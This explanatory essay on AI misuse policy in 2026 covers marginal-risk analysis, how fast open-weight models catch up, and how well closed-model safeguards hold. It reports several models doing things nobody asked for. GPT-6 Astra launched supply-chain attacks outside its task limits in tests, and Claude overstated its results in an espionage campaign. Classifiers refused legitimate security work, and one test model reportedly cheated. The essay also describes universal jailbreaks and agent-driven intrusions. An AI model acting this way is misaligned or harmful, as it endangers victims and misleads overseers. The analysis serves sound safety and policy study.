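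Concern about concentration also justifies having plenty of good open models more clearly than it justifies releasing any particular one. For example, a hospital that wants independence from its supplier needs a model that can summarise patient records, but it doesn't need that model to be able to write exploits.

### The marginal-risk method

Kapoor and colleagues argue that critics of open models often measure what a model can do rather than what it adds to existing sources. If a library or search engine already explains how a dangerous pathogen spreads, a model that gives the same explanation adds little. They set out six steps for estimating what an open model adds, and in 2024 they applied them to the automated search for software flaws.

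| Step | Question | Their answer for flaw-finding in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Individuals, small groups or states search software for flaws to exploit |
| Existing risk | What can they do without open models? | Attackers already have automated tools, some of them free |
| Existing defences | What already limits the harm? | Layered security, defenders' own scans, and rewards for reporting flaws |
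| Evidence of marginal risk | What do open models add? | No known case of attackers succeeding at this with an open model |
| Ease of defence | Can new or improved defences deal with the addition? | Yes; defenders can use AI too, and have better access to their own systems |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What has to remain true? | Defenders keep better tools and invest in using them, and better models don't dramatically favour attackers |

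They concluded that the marginal risk was low. But the method does not always favour openness. They found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of people made without their consent, because open image models let non-experts produce such pictures of specific people and defences were hard to devise. They also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse, each on a different threat, and found that six had left part of the analysis incomplete, so those studies had neither established an added risk nor ruled one out.

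The low rating for flaw-finding no longer fits the strongest models. It rested on a lack of known cases and on assumptions about the future, and Kapoor and colleagues expected the risk to change as models improved. By 2026 Mythos Preview was finding serious flaws faster than maintainers could patch them. Defenders had better tools for a time, partly because Anthropic had held its model back. Someone who cites the 2024 result in favour of open release is therefore relying on a defenders' lead that restricted release helped to create.

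Analysts can still use the method and repeat it with new evidence. Nathan Lambert, who writes in favour of open models, forecast that even an open-weight Mythos would have accelerated existing trouble rather than caused a step change, though he admits in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) that he is nervous about the prediction. The ease-of-defence step may matter most in biology. Defences there are slow, which worried Amodei, so even a small addition to an attacker's abilities could do great damage.

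The added risk of an open-weight model also depends on whether it is compared with a search engine, a closed model or the open-weight models that people already have. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, since its safeguards may fail. An open release adds less risk when attackers can easily get past a closed model's safeguards.

Comparing each model only with the one before it can hide a large increase in risk. If ten releases in a row each add 10% to what an attacker can do, each looks minor, but together they multiply the attacker's abilities by about 2.6 (1.1¹⁰). An analyst can avoid this by also comparing each release with what was available on a fixed date. The method estimates the added risk of a release but, as its creators acknowledge, provides no way to weigh that risk against the benefits.

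### Harm that a model cannot see

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the researchers behind the marginal-risk method, make a related case in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology. They argue that whether an output does harm usually depends on information the model doesn't have. For example, a phishing email may just mention an urgent deadline and ask an employee to open a link. The danger is in the linked page, which the model has no access to. A model that refused to write every such email would also refuse ordinary office correspondence.

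Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. They make exceptions for material that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that some safety measures do make sense inside the model and that developers should decide case by case where to put them.

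The Hugging Face refusals support the essay's argument. The closed models could process the attack commands but had no way to establish that the person sending them was the victim. The argument is weaker for agents because they carry out more of the task. A model that writes one email has almost no information about its purpose, whereas an agent that breaks into a server, reads the patient files and copies them elsewhere has a record of most of the crime. It may still be unable to tell whether the hospital hired the user to test its defences.

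The essay also supports open release less than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that training a model to refuse can prevent misuse, but they consider monitoring a notable potential safety advantage of closed models, partly because the risk of suspension or prosecution may deter some users. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor propose requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. That would cover companies that rent out access to open-weight models, but it would do little about an attacker who runs one privately.

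## The case that controls only buy time

On the third view, a developer's controls prevent a harmful task only until a model without effective controls can do it. The value of these controls therefore depends mainly on what defenders do before then.

UK AISI describes the lag, which it put at four to seven months for cyber abilities in mid-2026, as a preparation window. Defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before the same abilities become available without the same safeguards. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) goes further, reading a June warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (those of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) as a sign that the agencies no longer think anyone can confine powerful offensive abilities to well-meaning users. But "moot" is too strong if defenders can make use of the window, because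 it still matters who has access during that time.

### Why limits on access wear off

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whatever model is currently most advanced. Such models always need enormous computing power, so few organisations can build them and a government can keep track of those that do. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid. The first model to reach that level may be extremely expensive, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster will often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later.

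The harm that someone can do with a model depends on the model's capabilities, not on whether better models exist. If a 2026 model can break into a power grid, the release of better models by 2028 does not in itself make the grid safer.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, cite OpenAI's GPT-3 as an example of falling training costs. The computing to train it cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A rule that applied above a fixed level of ability would therefore cover more and smaller developers each year, and perhaps one day individual citizens. Bernardi and colleagues consider regulating so many people impractical and undesirable.

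Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of it. Real nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, and were somewhat enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium. Computer chips are a weaker bottleneck. Toner thinks export controls on chips could limit who builds the largest clusters, but would be useless against someone with eight graphics processors in a basement.

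### Adaptation buffers

Instead of permanent restriction, Toner proposes making good use of what she calls an *adaptation buffer*, a limited period in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. The buffer begins when someone can clearly forecast an ability and ends when that ability is widely available. Developers and governments can lengthen it by forecasting earlier or by delaying wide release. Toner supports both, including the current practice of keeping the newest models private.

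For cybersecurity, she suggests helping the operators of critical infrastructure rework their defences, building the best available models into defensive software, and planning for recovery from attacks that affect the whole economy. She stresses that she isn't a security expert and that these are only examples.

Bernardi and colleagues distinguish measures that change what models can do or who can use them, which include every deployment control, from *adaptation*, which reduces the harm from abilities that have already spread. Adaptation can work at three points, regardless of which model an attacker uses. In the hospital case, a credible threat of prosecution might deter the attacker (avoidance). Patched software and strict limits on who can open the patient records might make the attack fail (defence). If it succeeds, backup systems and a rehearsed recovery plan limit the damage (remedy).

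But such measures can be slow. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They recommend staged release partly because it gives people more time to adapt.

### Which tasks the controls still protect

In the meantime, controls can make a capable model less useful to abusers. Suppose an abuser chooses whichever available model is most useful with its controls in place. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, it either refuses or passes the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, as *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains. However capable Fable 5 is, it is therefore no more useful to the abuser than Opus 4.8 for flagged requests.

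Now rank tasks by difficulty. Let *U* be the hardest task that the best uncontrolled model can do, and *F* the hardest that the best closed model could do if its controls were off. A task of difficulty *d* falls into one of three ranges:

- If *d* ≤ *U*, closed developers' controls give no protection, because the abuser uses the uncontrolled model.
- If *U* < *d* ≤ *F*, the controls protect, as long as they hold.
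- If *d* > *F*, no model can do the task yet.

The window for any one task runs from the day *F* reaches it to the day *U* does. If open and closed models improve at the same pace, some tasks will always lie between *U* and *F*, but each will stay there only for a while.

The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that in mid-2026 the closed models GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 nearly completed AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the open-weight GLM-5.2 only got about as far as the older Opus 4.5. Developers' controls could therefore still restrict access to models capable of the later steps, but attackers could already use an open-weight model for the early ones.

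GLM-5.3 then raised *U*, but more for some skills than others. Z.AI reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding and confirming software flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Nobody had independently verified these results. If they are right, controls on finding flaws had lost most of their value by August, but controls on turning flaws into attacks had not.

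*U* should also include what people can do without a restricted model. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that, without using such models, researchers can already find many of the flaws that Mythos finds.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for about two weeks, which puts their release at about 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic's announcement.

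Anthropic's own tests support treating GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview as roughly comparable. On ExploitBench, which uses real flaws in part of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

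The length of the window depends on which releases start and stop the clock.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 released, December 2025 | GLM-5.3 weights, about 28 August | 240 to 270 |
| Mythos Preview announced, 7 April | GLM-5.3 weights, about 28 August | 143 |
| Mythos Preview announced, 7 April | GLM-5.3 on Z.AI's own service, 14 August | 129 |
| Fable 5 released, 9 June | GLM-5.3 weights, about 28 August | 80 |
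| Mythos Preview announced, 7 April | GLM-5.2 weights, 16 June | 70 |

The longest estimate of the time controls buy comes from tests by the security company Irregular. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attack scenarios, and Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2. The shortest estimate covers only finding flaws, which GLM-5.2 already did about as well as Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, according to Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*.

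Some defenders also had more time than others. Glasswing's launch partners had the full 143 days, but the organisations that joined on 2 June had 87. Everyone else had to wait for Fable 5, and the government's export controls then made it unavailable for about 19 of the remaining 80 days. Most organisations therefore had about 61 days of access to a model that would not write exploits for them.

Z.AI's decision to hold back the weights accounts for only 14 of the 143 days. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the permanent limits at OpenAI and Anthropic. But even a permanent limit gives only temporary protection if other companies keep publishing better models.

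### How abusers actually choose

The model assumes that abusers know which uncontrolled AI model is best. The best one changed at least twice in the summer of 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, which had been the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June. GLM-5.3 followed in August. An abuser who settled on a model in June would soon have had an outdated one. But developers publish their test scores, so a professional criminal could easily keep up.

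The case also depends on abusers being able to afford the best uncontrolled model. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long run on one of its simulated networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. But those prices are for hosted services, where the host could watch for misuse. Self-hosting GLM-5.2 would take far more memory than a gaming computer has, since its 744 billion parameters would fill 744 gigabytes at one byte each. A criminal group could probably rent enough hardware, but a lone amateur might struggle to.

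This argument's weakest assumption is that abusers gain nothing from a closed model's convenience. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* argues that privately run agents could transform cybercrime because they can help with many tasks at once. Yet Saxe's examples of agents carrying out break-ins come from Anthropic's reports on the misuse of Claude, a closed model that those attackers used although open-weight ones were available. Other attackers do use open tools. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

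Controls on closed models can therefore stop some people from doing things that an open-weight model would have done for them, so controls may protect more below *U* than the simple model implies. They may also protect less above *U*, because an abuser can use a closed model for steps that look innocent and an open one for the steps the closed model refuses. Together, the two may complete a task that is too hard for the open model alone.

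### Patches and vaccines

A window helps most when defenders can finish their work before it closes. With software they often can, because installing a fix closes the flaw. Suppose a fix takes 30 days to write and another 60 to install everywhere. A defender who started on 7 April would finish 53 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out, but one who had to wait until 9 June for Fable 5 would finish ten days after they came out.

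These repair times are invented, and real ones can be much longer. Z.AI said its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, but only 53 of them were public when it launched GLM-5.3, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. The developer kept the rest confidential while it notified the projects.

Publicity about a flaw also helps attackers. Kumari reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two known flaws into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) predicted in April that attackers would increasingly exploit known flaws that organisations had not yet patched. The window therefore helps a company that installs updates within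 days more than a hospital with old equipment that it can't easily update.

Biological defences have no equivalent of a software update. Toner's suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and developing drugs that work against many viruses. A government could start buying masks at once, but a new drug needs research, trials and factories. If a defence took five years to develop, a window of 143 days would cover about 8% of that time. The window may be longer or shorter in biology, since AISI warns that its cyber results are not evidence about other abilities.

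Work on slow defences therefore has to begin from a forecast, well before a dangerous model exists. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices create known pathogens. A short delay in release still postpones the danger, but defenders can do much less with that time in biology than in software. Someone who thinks controls only buy time therefore has reason to want biological controls to last for years, which is close to what supporters of universal controls want.

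### Does a deadline encourage people to give up?

Critics could object that predicting when controls will fail makes the failure more likely. If everyone expects an open-weight model to catch up within five months, closed developers have less reason to pay for safeguards, and governments have less reason to require them. An open-weight developer can justify a release by assuming that a competitor would soon publish a similar model anyway. But the lag depends partly on such decisions. Z.AI specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws, Axios reports, and it could have held back the weights for longer than two weeks.

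Toner replies that delay can be worthwhile even if it can't last. She criticises opponents of restrictions who argue only that permanent ones would be draconian and ineffective, because that does nothing about the danger. She also says that readers who conclude they can relax have misunderstood her. A deadline gives local governments, companies and individuals a reason to start work without waiting for a global agreement. This answers the claim that temporary controls are pointless, but Toner offers no evidence on whether people who hear of a deadline prepare or give up.

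She is less confident about what happens if AI advances very quickly. Several new threats might arrive at once, or a new technique might suddenly make already-public models much better at hacking. GLM-5.3 shows that the second is realistic. Z.AI says it made the model by training GLM-5.2's base model further, which raised its ExploitBench score from 24.4% to 54.4% within about two months.

A reader who commented on Toner's essay asked why developers should not simply slow down, if they can coordinate. A slowdown at the frontier would not give defenders more time before open-weight models gain the abilities that closed models already have, because open-weight developers would keep catching up. But it would leave defenders with fewer new threats to prepare for at once.

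## How well controls hold on closed models

Expert testers have found ways past the safeguards on nearly all the closed models they have attacked. This can take from minutes to many hours, depending more on how much the developer has invested in safeguards than on how capable the model is. Developers can also catch people who misuse a model despite its safeguards, although some of the harm may be done by then.

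### From ten minutes to seven hours

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes tests in which AISI staff pose as attackers. They found a *universal jailbreak* for every system they tested, meaning a technique that works on many different harmful requests to the same model. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

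AISI tested the safeguards of two leading models, released six months apart, against requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to get past the first model's safeguards, using a publicly known weakness. The second model's took more than seven hours and required a new technique. AISI attributes such progress to extra layers of protection, including better refusal training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known weaknesses.

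Seven hours is only one working day for a specialist, so the delay would barely slow a well-funded team. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer, and some novices might never succeed. AISI's staff also work with the companies whose models they test, so they presumably keep their accounts after a failed attempt, whereas a criminal might lose theirs.

The comparison also shows safeguards at their best, because developers defend against biological misuse more heavily than against almost any other kind. AISI needed much less time to get past the same model's safeguards on other subjects. Simple, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent models from other developers, even on biology. In some cases a model answered a harmful request without any jailbreak.

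More capable models are not reliably better protected. AISI and the security company Gray Swan compared models' scores on a standard science test with how well they resisted human attackers in a public competition. Test scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the work and money a developer puts into them. A developer with weak safeguards could therefore improve them without building a better model, which helps the case for requiring controls everywhere.

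Safeguards against cyber misuse could still be bypassed in mid-2026. Forkast, a news site, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol that kept working through long tasks, such as finding flaws and developing exploits. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI acknowledges in its safety documentation for the model that AISI succeeded in every round of testing before launch, sometimes within hours, and says it then blocked the specific attacks AISI had reported. AISI expected further testing to turn up similar attacks.

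This result is serious for agents because someone attacking the hospital in the earlier example would need the model to keep cooperating for hours. A jailbreak that extracts only one forbidden answer may be of little use to them, but AISI's jailbreaks sustained the cooperation they would need. The attacker might still have been noticed in that time, since a developer can detect a pattern of activity that its classifiers let through.

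### What classifiers catch and what they cost

Anthropic has measured the protection classifiers give and the overhead of running them. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. One classifier checks the user's input, and another checks the model's answer as it is generated and can stop it partway through. The work focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

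Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early version of Claude's safety classifiers. None found a universal jailbreak that drew out as much detail as an unprotected model would give on most of the test questions. That version also refused too many harmless requests, so the researchers built a more practical one and tested it with automatically generated attacks. The new classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the share of ordinary user traffic that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

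Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system for a week in February 2025. Four of the several hundred participants got answers to all eight forbidden questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The automated tests had therefore given a fair idea of how rarely attacks succeed, but a few determined people still got past the system.

Later versions use much less computing power and refuse fewer requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, describes a system in which a classifier that needs little computing power checks all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. Classification took one-fortieth of the computing power it would have taken if their standard classifier had read everything. The system refused 500 of every million requests in real traffic, while the 2025 system had added about 3,800 refusals per million.

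These figures understate the burden classifiers place on some users, because they are averages over all users, very few of whom ask about dangerous pathogens. A virologist would meet many more refusals than someone planning a holiday. The problem is worse in cybersecurity, where professionals do many of the same things as attackers. AISI observes that a type of misuse is easier to defend against when the requests it involves have few harmless uses.

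Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, but it acknowledges that their "safety margin", which is wider than on earlier models, blocks a large fraction of the requests it considers low-risk. The classifiers are not meant to block uses that Anthropic lists as harmless, including log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart to see how it works. In July, Fable and Opus refused to help Hugging Face with largely this kind of work, because the classifiers could not reliably recognise it as allowed.

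A developer can reduce these refusals by narrowing the margin, but this risks letting more dangerous requests through. Better classifiers would reduce both problems, as Anthropic's did between 2025 and 2026. No published figures show the same progress for cyber classifiers, whose task is harder.

### Safeguards differ widely between developers

Developers usually compare a model's safeguards with those of its own predecessor, so outsiders learn little about how safeguards differ between companies. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI published a comparison of four leading models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker using FAR.AI's automated tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each model. FAR.AI defined a universal jailbreak as one that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests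 in a subject area, such as biology or cyber attack.

| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 for all subjects; $24 for cyber alone |

FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weaker models. Some used material anyone could find with a short web search. Other developers already had working defences against all the types of attack involved, so FAR.AI blames a lack of investment more than technical limits. It has proposed those defences as a minimum standard, which a government could use when buying AI services.

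The costs are for a low-effort attacker, and FAR.AI tested only some of the attacks it knew about. AISI's experts got past GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards, but FAR.AI's automated search did not. These results are compatible because AISI's staff could invent new techniques, and OpenAI had blocked the ones they reported before launch. Together, the results suggest that the best safeguards stop attackers who reuse known methods, but not specialists who have time to develop new ones.

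An abuser who fails with Claude can try Grok. If a closed model's safeguards can be broken for $58 and the model is more capable than the best open-weight one, the open-weight model adds little to the abuser's options until the closed model's developer repairs those safeguards.

An open-weight developer can also leave its hosted model almost unprotected, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.2. The nonprofit SaferAI tested the model on Z.AI's own service in August 2026, when GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks with both harmful and harmless uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI had to leave one benchmark unfinished. Z.AI could have screened the requests, because they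 passed through its own servers.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports a US government test in which the model refused most of 30 cyber requests that each had an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It still refused most of them when CAISI tried the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which tended to make its answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing exploits over many steps without such a stated purpose.

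CAISI ran the model on its own computers, so it measured only the protections Z.AI had trained into the weights. SaferAI used Z.AI's service and got the same result on technical tasks, which suggests that the service added little protection for those tasks. The model reacts to requests that sound criminal, but much less to work that is dangerous whatever its stated purpose, even though an agent helps an attacker most with that kind of work.

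GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the US models did, but fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI scored the answers for detail, not correctness, so this comparison doesn't show how much the extra answers would help someone make a weapon.

More refusals do not always mean better safeguards. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on a list of malicious requests but be useless to a hospital's security team. Opus 4.7's refusals stopped SaferAI's evaluators, who had a legitimate reason to ask. A fair comparison would also count the authorised requests each model blocked, which neither SaferAI's reported result nor FAR.AI's dollar figures include.

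In a comparison by Anthropic, Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards on GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the test, while the same attempts failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was comparing its own product with a competitor's, so FAR.AI's independent result for Fable 5 is better evidence that Claude's safeguards are strong.

Broader safety rankings can hide these differences. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) grades nine developers, from B+ for Anthropic to F+ for Mistral. Some of its tests measure whether models help with weapons or hacking, but others cover political manipulation or whether a model says it wants power. xAI ranks third, ahead of Google, even though FAR.AI found Grok the cheapest to break of the four models it tested. Judging how well a model resists misuse requires a test that measures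 only that.

### Two cases that Anthropic caught late

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the most detailed public account of agent misuse on a closed model. In mid-September 2025 the company noticed suspicious activity by a group it calls GTG-1002, and it is highly confident that the Chinese state sponsors the group. GTG-1002 used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

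The operators hid the purpose of the work from Claude. Anthropic estimates that the model carried out 80% to 90% of the campaign, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. Before Anthropic stopped the campaign, Claude had examined networks, found and exploited weaknesses, collected passwords and taken private data from some of the victims. The operators had to check its results because it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery.

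During a ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The bans could not recover the stolen data or stop the state-backed group from opening new accounts or switching to another model. The warnings may have achieved more, because a victim that knows about a break-in can replace its passwords and shut the intruder out. Anthropic also used the case to improve its detection of similar activity.

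Refusal training and screening failed in this case, but later monitoring worked. If the group had hosted its own model, Anthropic would have had no accounts to examine, and the victims would have had to discover the break-ins themselves. The case is therefore evidence for monitoring, even though the attackers succeeded several times. The published details come from Anthropic's own investigation, and the company has an interest in showing that its models are powerful and that it catches abuse.

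The second case is the biology-related misuse of Claude that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts. It claimed that these uses could have supported weapons development, not that anybody was building a weapon, and research on a dangerous pathogen can have a medical purpose. The bans prevented further help through those accounts, but the users kept whatever they had already learned.

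A ban partway through a biological project may still do more good than one after a data theft, because laboratory work takes time and people run into problems that written instructions don't solve. In AISI's internal studies, novices with access to a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. A ban halfway through may therefore remove the help that matters most. It does less good if the person can switch to another company's model, and CAISI's results suggest that GLM-5.2 would answer more of the questions than Claude.

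In both cases the abuser got some help before being caught. How much help an abuser gets depends on how fast the developer reacts, and an agent that works around the clock can do a lot of damage in a few days. Companies seldom publish how long abusers were active before detection, so outsiders can't tell whether these two cases were typical. The disclosures also cover only the misuse that Anthropic found.

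### Why identity checks matter

Bans work poorly if a banned person can simply return. Suppose that each attempt at some harmful task has a 0.1% chance of succeeding unseen and a 20% chance of getting the account banned. In the remaining 79.9% of cases the attempt fails and the user tries again. Every account then ends in either a success or a ban, and the chance that the success comes first is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.2) ≈ 0.5%.

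The average account lasts about five attempts, and 199 out of 200 achieve nothing. But a person who can open 100 accounts has a much better chance. The probability that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

If the developer doubled the chance of a ban to 40% per attempt, the abuser with 100 accounts would still succeed about 22% of the time. If an identity check instead limited the abuser to five accounts, the chance of success would fall to about 2.5%. In this example, making it harder to return after a ban reduces abuse more than doubling the detection rate.

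All these numbers are invented, and real attempts are not independent. An abuser learns from failures, and a technique that works once will probably work again. The developer also learns, and may link accounts that share a payment card or make similar requests. These effects can greatly change the result. Suppose that one abuser in ten has a technique that works 1% of the time, and the other nine have techniques that never work. The average success rate is still 0.1% per attempt, but the chance that a randomly chosen abuser succeeds with 100 accounts falls from 39% to about 10%. The abuser with the working technique is still almost certain to succeed, and can then do so repeatedly, so repairing the safeguard quickly matters more in that case than another ban.

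The calculation also assumes that one success is enough. This may be true for getting a single dangerous answer, but not for attacking a hospital, which takes many steps.

A state-backed group such as GTG-1002 could probably pass identity checks with false or stolen identities, and many honest users would object to showing a passport to use a chatbot. OpenAI and Anthropic ask for government ID when individuals apply for fewer restrictions on security work. This applies the strongest check to the most dangerous functions, but it doesn't limit how many standard accounts a person opens.

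### Why the government suspended Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 was suspended in June 2026 under US government restrictions prompted by a cybersecurity jailbreak, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Anthropic has since addressed the jailbreak, and the government lifted the restrictions after 18 days.

The classifier's failure does not fully explain why everyone lost access, because the order covered only foreign nationals. With a working nationality check, US citizens could have kept using the model while Anthropic repaired the classifier. No criminal attack prompted the order, so the case shows how a government reacted to a possible danger, but not how much harm the failure would have caused.

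Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide how serious the jailbreak was. Axios reported later that month that industry-wide confusion about how to measure AI risk was slowing preparations for AI-assisted attacks. After the model returned, Anthropic published its draft severity scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it had been developing with its Glasswing partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

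An assessor scores a jailbreak on capability gain (what it adds to an attacker's existing tools), breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability, then adds up the scores. A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. One that produces many wrong answers scores lower on capability gain, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the right ones. The highest score is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up an expert, with severe consequences if misused.

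The total gives a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a jailbreak exposed a previously unknown flaw in widely used software, even if the technique worked only once. They might also raise it if the developer could not quickly repair the safeguard, or if the jailbreak became more dangerous when combined with another.

The scale would have let outsiders test the competing claims about Fable 5. Anthropic maintained that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work. If other available models could do the same work, the capability gain was zero and the jailbreak belonged at CJS-0. If the jailbreak let Fable find flaws that other models could not, the government had a better case. The comparison is useful even if Anthropic is not neutral, provided that someone else can repeat it.

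The scale compares a jailbreak with what attackers already have. If other developers release capable models with weak safeguards, scores could keep falling even as attacks become more common. A low score therefore does not mean that the general level of danger is low.

Test results that look alike can also mean different things on this scale. FAR.AI's $24 figure for Grok's cyber safeguards measures what it costs an attacker to find a jailbreak, and AISI's seven hours measures how much expert effort it takes. Both mostly concern discoverability, and neither measures how much the unlocked model helps an attacker, which depends on what the model can do and what else is available to the attacker.

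### Tests with the safeguards switched off

Developers and government testers often turn off some of a model's controls to find out what it can do. When CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models on ExploitBench, it disabled the safeguards around Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, but not the refusal training inside them. Mythos Preview captured 57.2% of the available points, Opus 4.8 38.1% and GLM-5.2 21.4%. The Opus 4.8 score overstates how much help someone with an ordinary account could get, because they would use the model with its classifiers on. CAISI tested safeguards separately, on the versions available to the public.

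The same practice matters for UK AISI's results on GPT-6 Astra. On 28 September 2026, UK AISI reported that in simulations the model carried out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software or services the victims rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and the targets were outside the limits of the task. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) gives the rate as 29.2% of runs for a pre-release version of Astra, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

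OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off during the tests, so the 29.2% does not measure how often the version sold to customers would complete such an attack. It also does not measure misuse, because the model acted without being told to. It does show what the controls have to contain and how a model may behave where they don't apply, as in the test where the break-in at Hugging Face began.

Controls on customers cover only part of the risk from a closed model. Staff and outside evaluators may work with a version that has fewer safeguards than any customer would get, and they rely on sandboxing, access limits and human monitoring. An incident report describes unsanctioned agent behaviour during a routine UK AISI cyber evaluation. On 1 October, UK AISI described recent security improvements to its evaluations and acknowledged that work remained.

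## How quickly open models catch up

A closed developer's controls, however strong, can prevent misuse only for tasks that no open-weight model can do yet. In most 2026 measurements, the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at carrying out cyberattacks. Estimates for a single model can differ by several months, depending on what the test measures and which closed model it is compared with.

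### How researchers measure a lag

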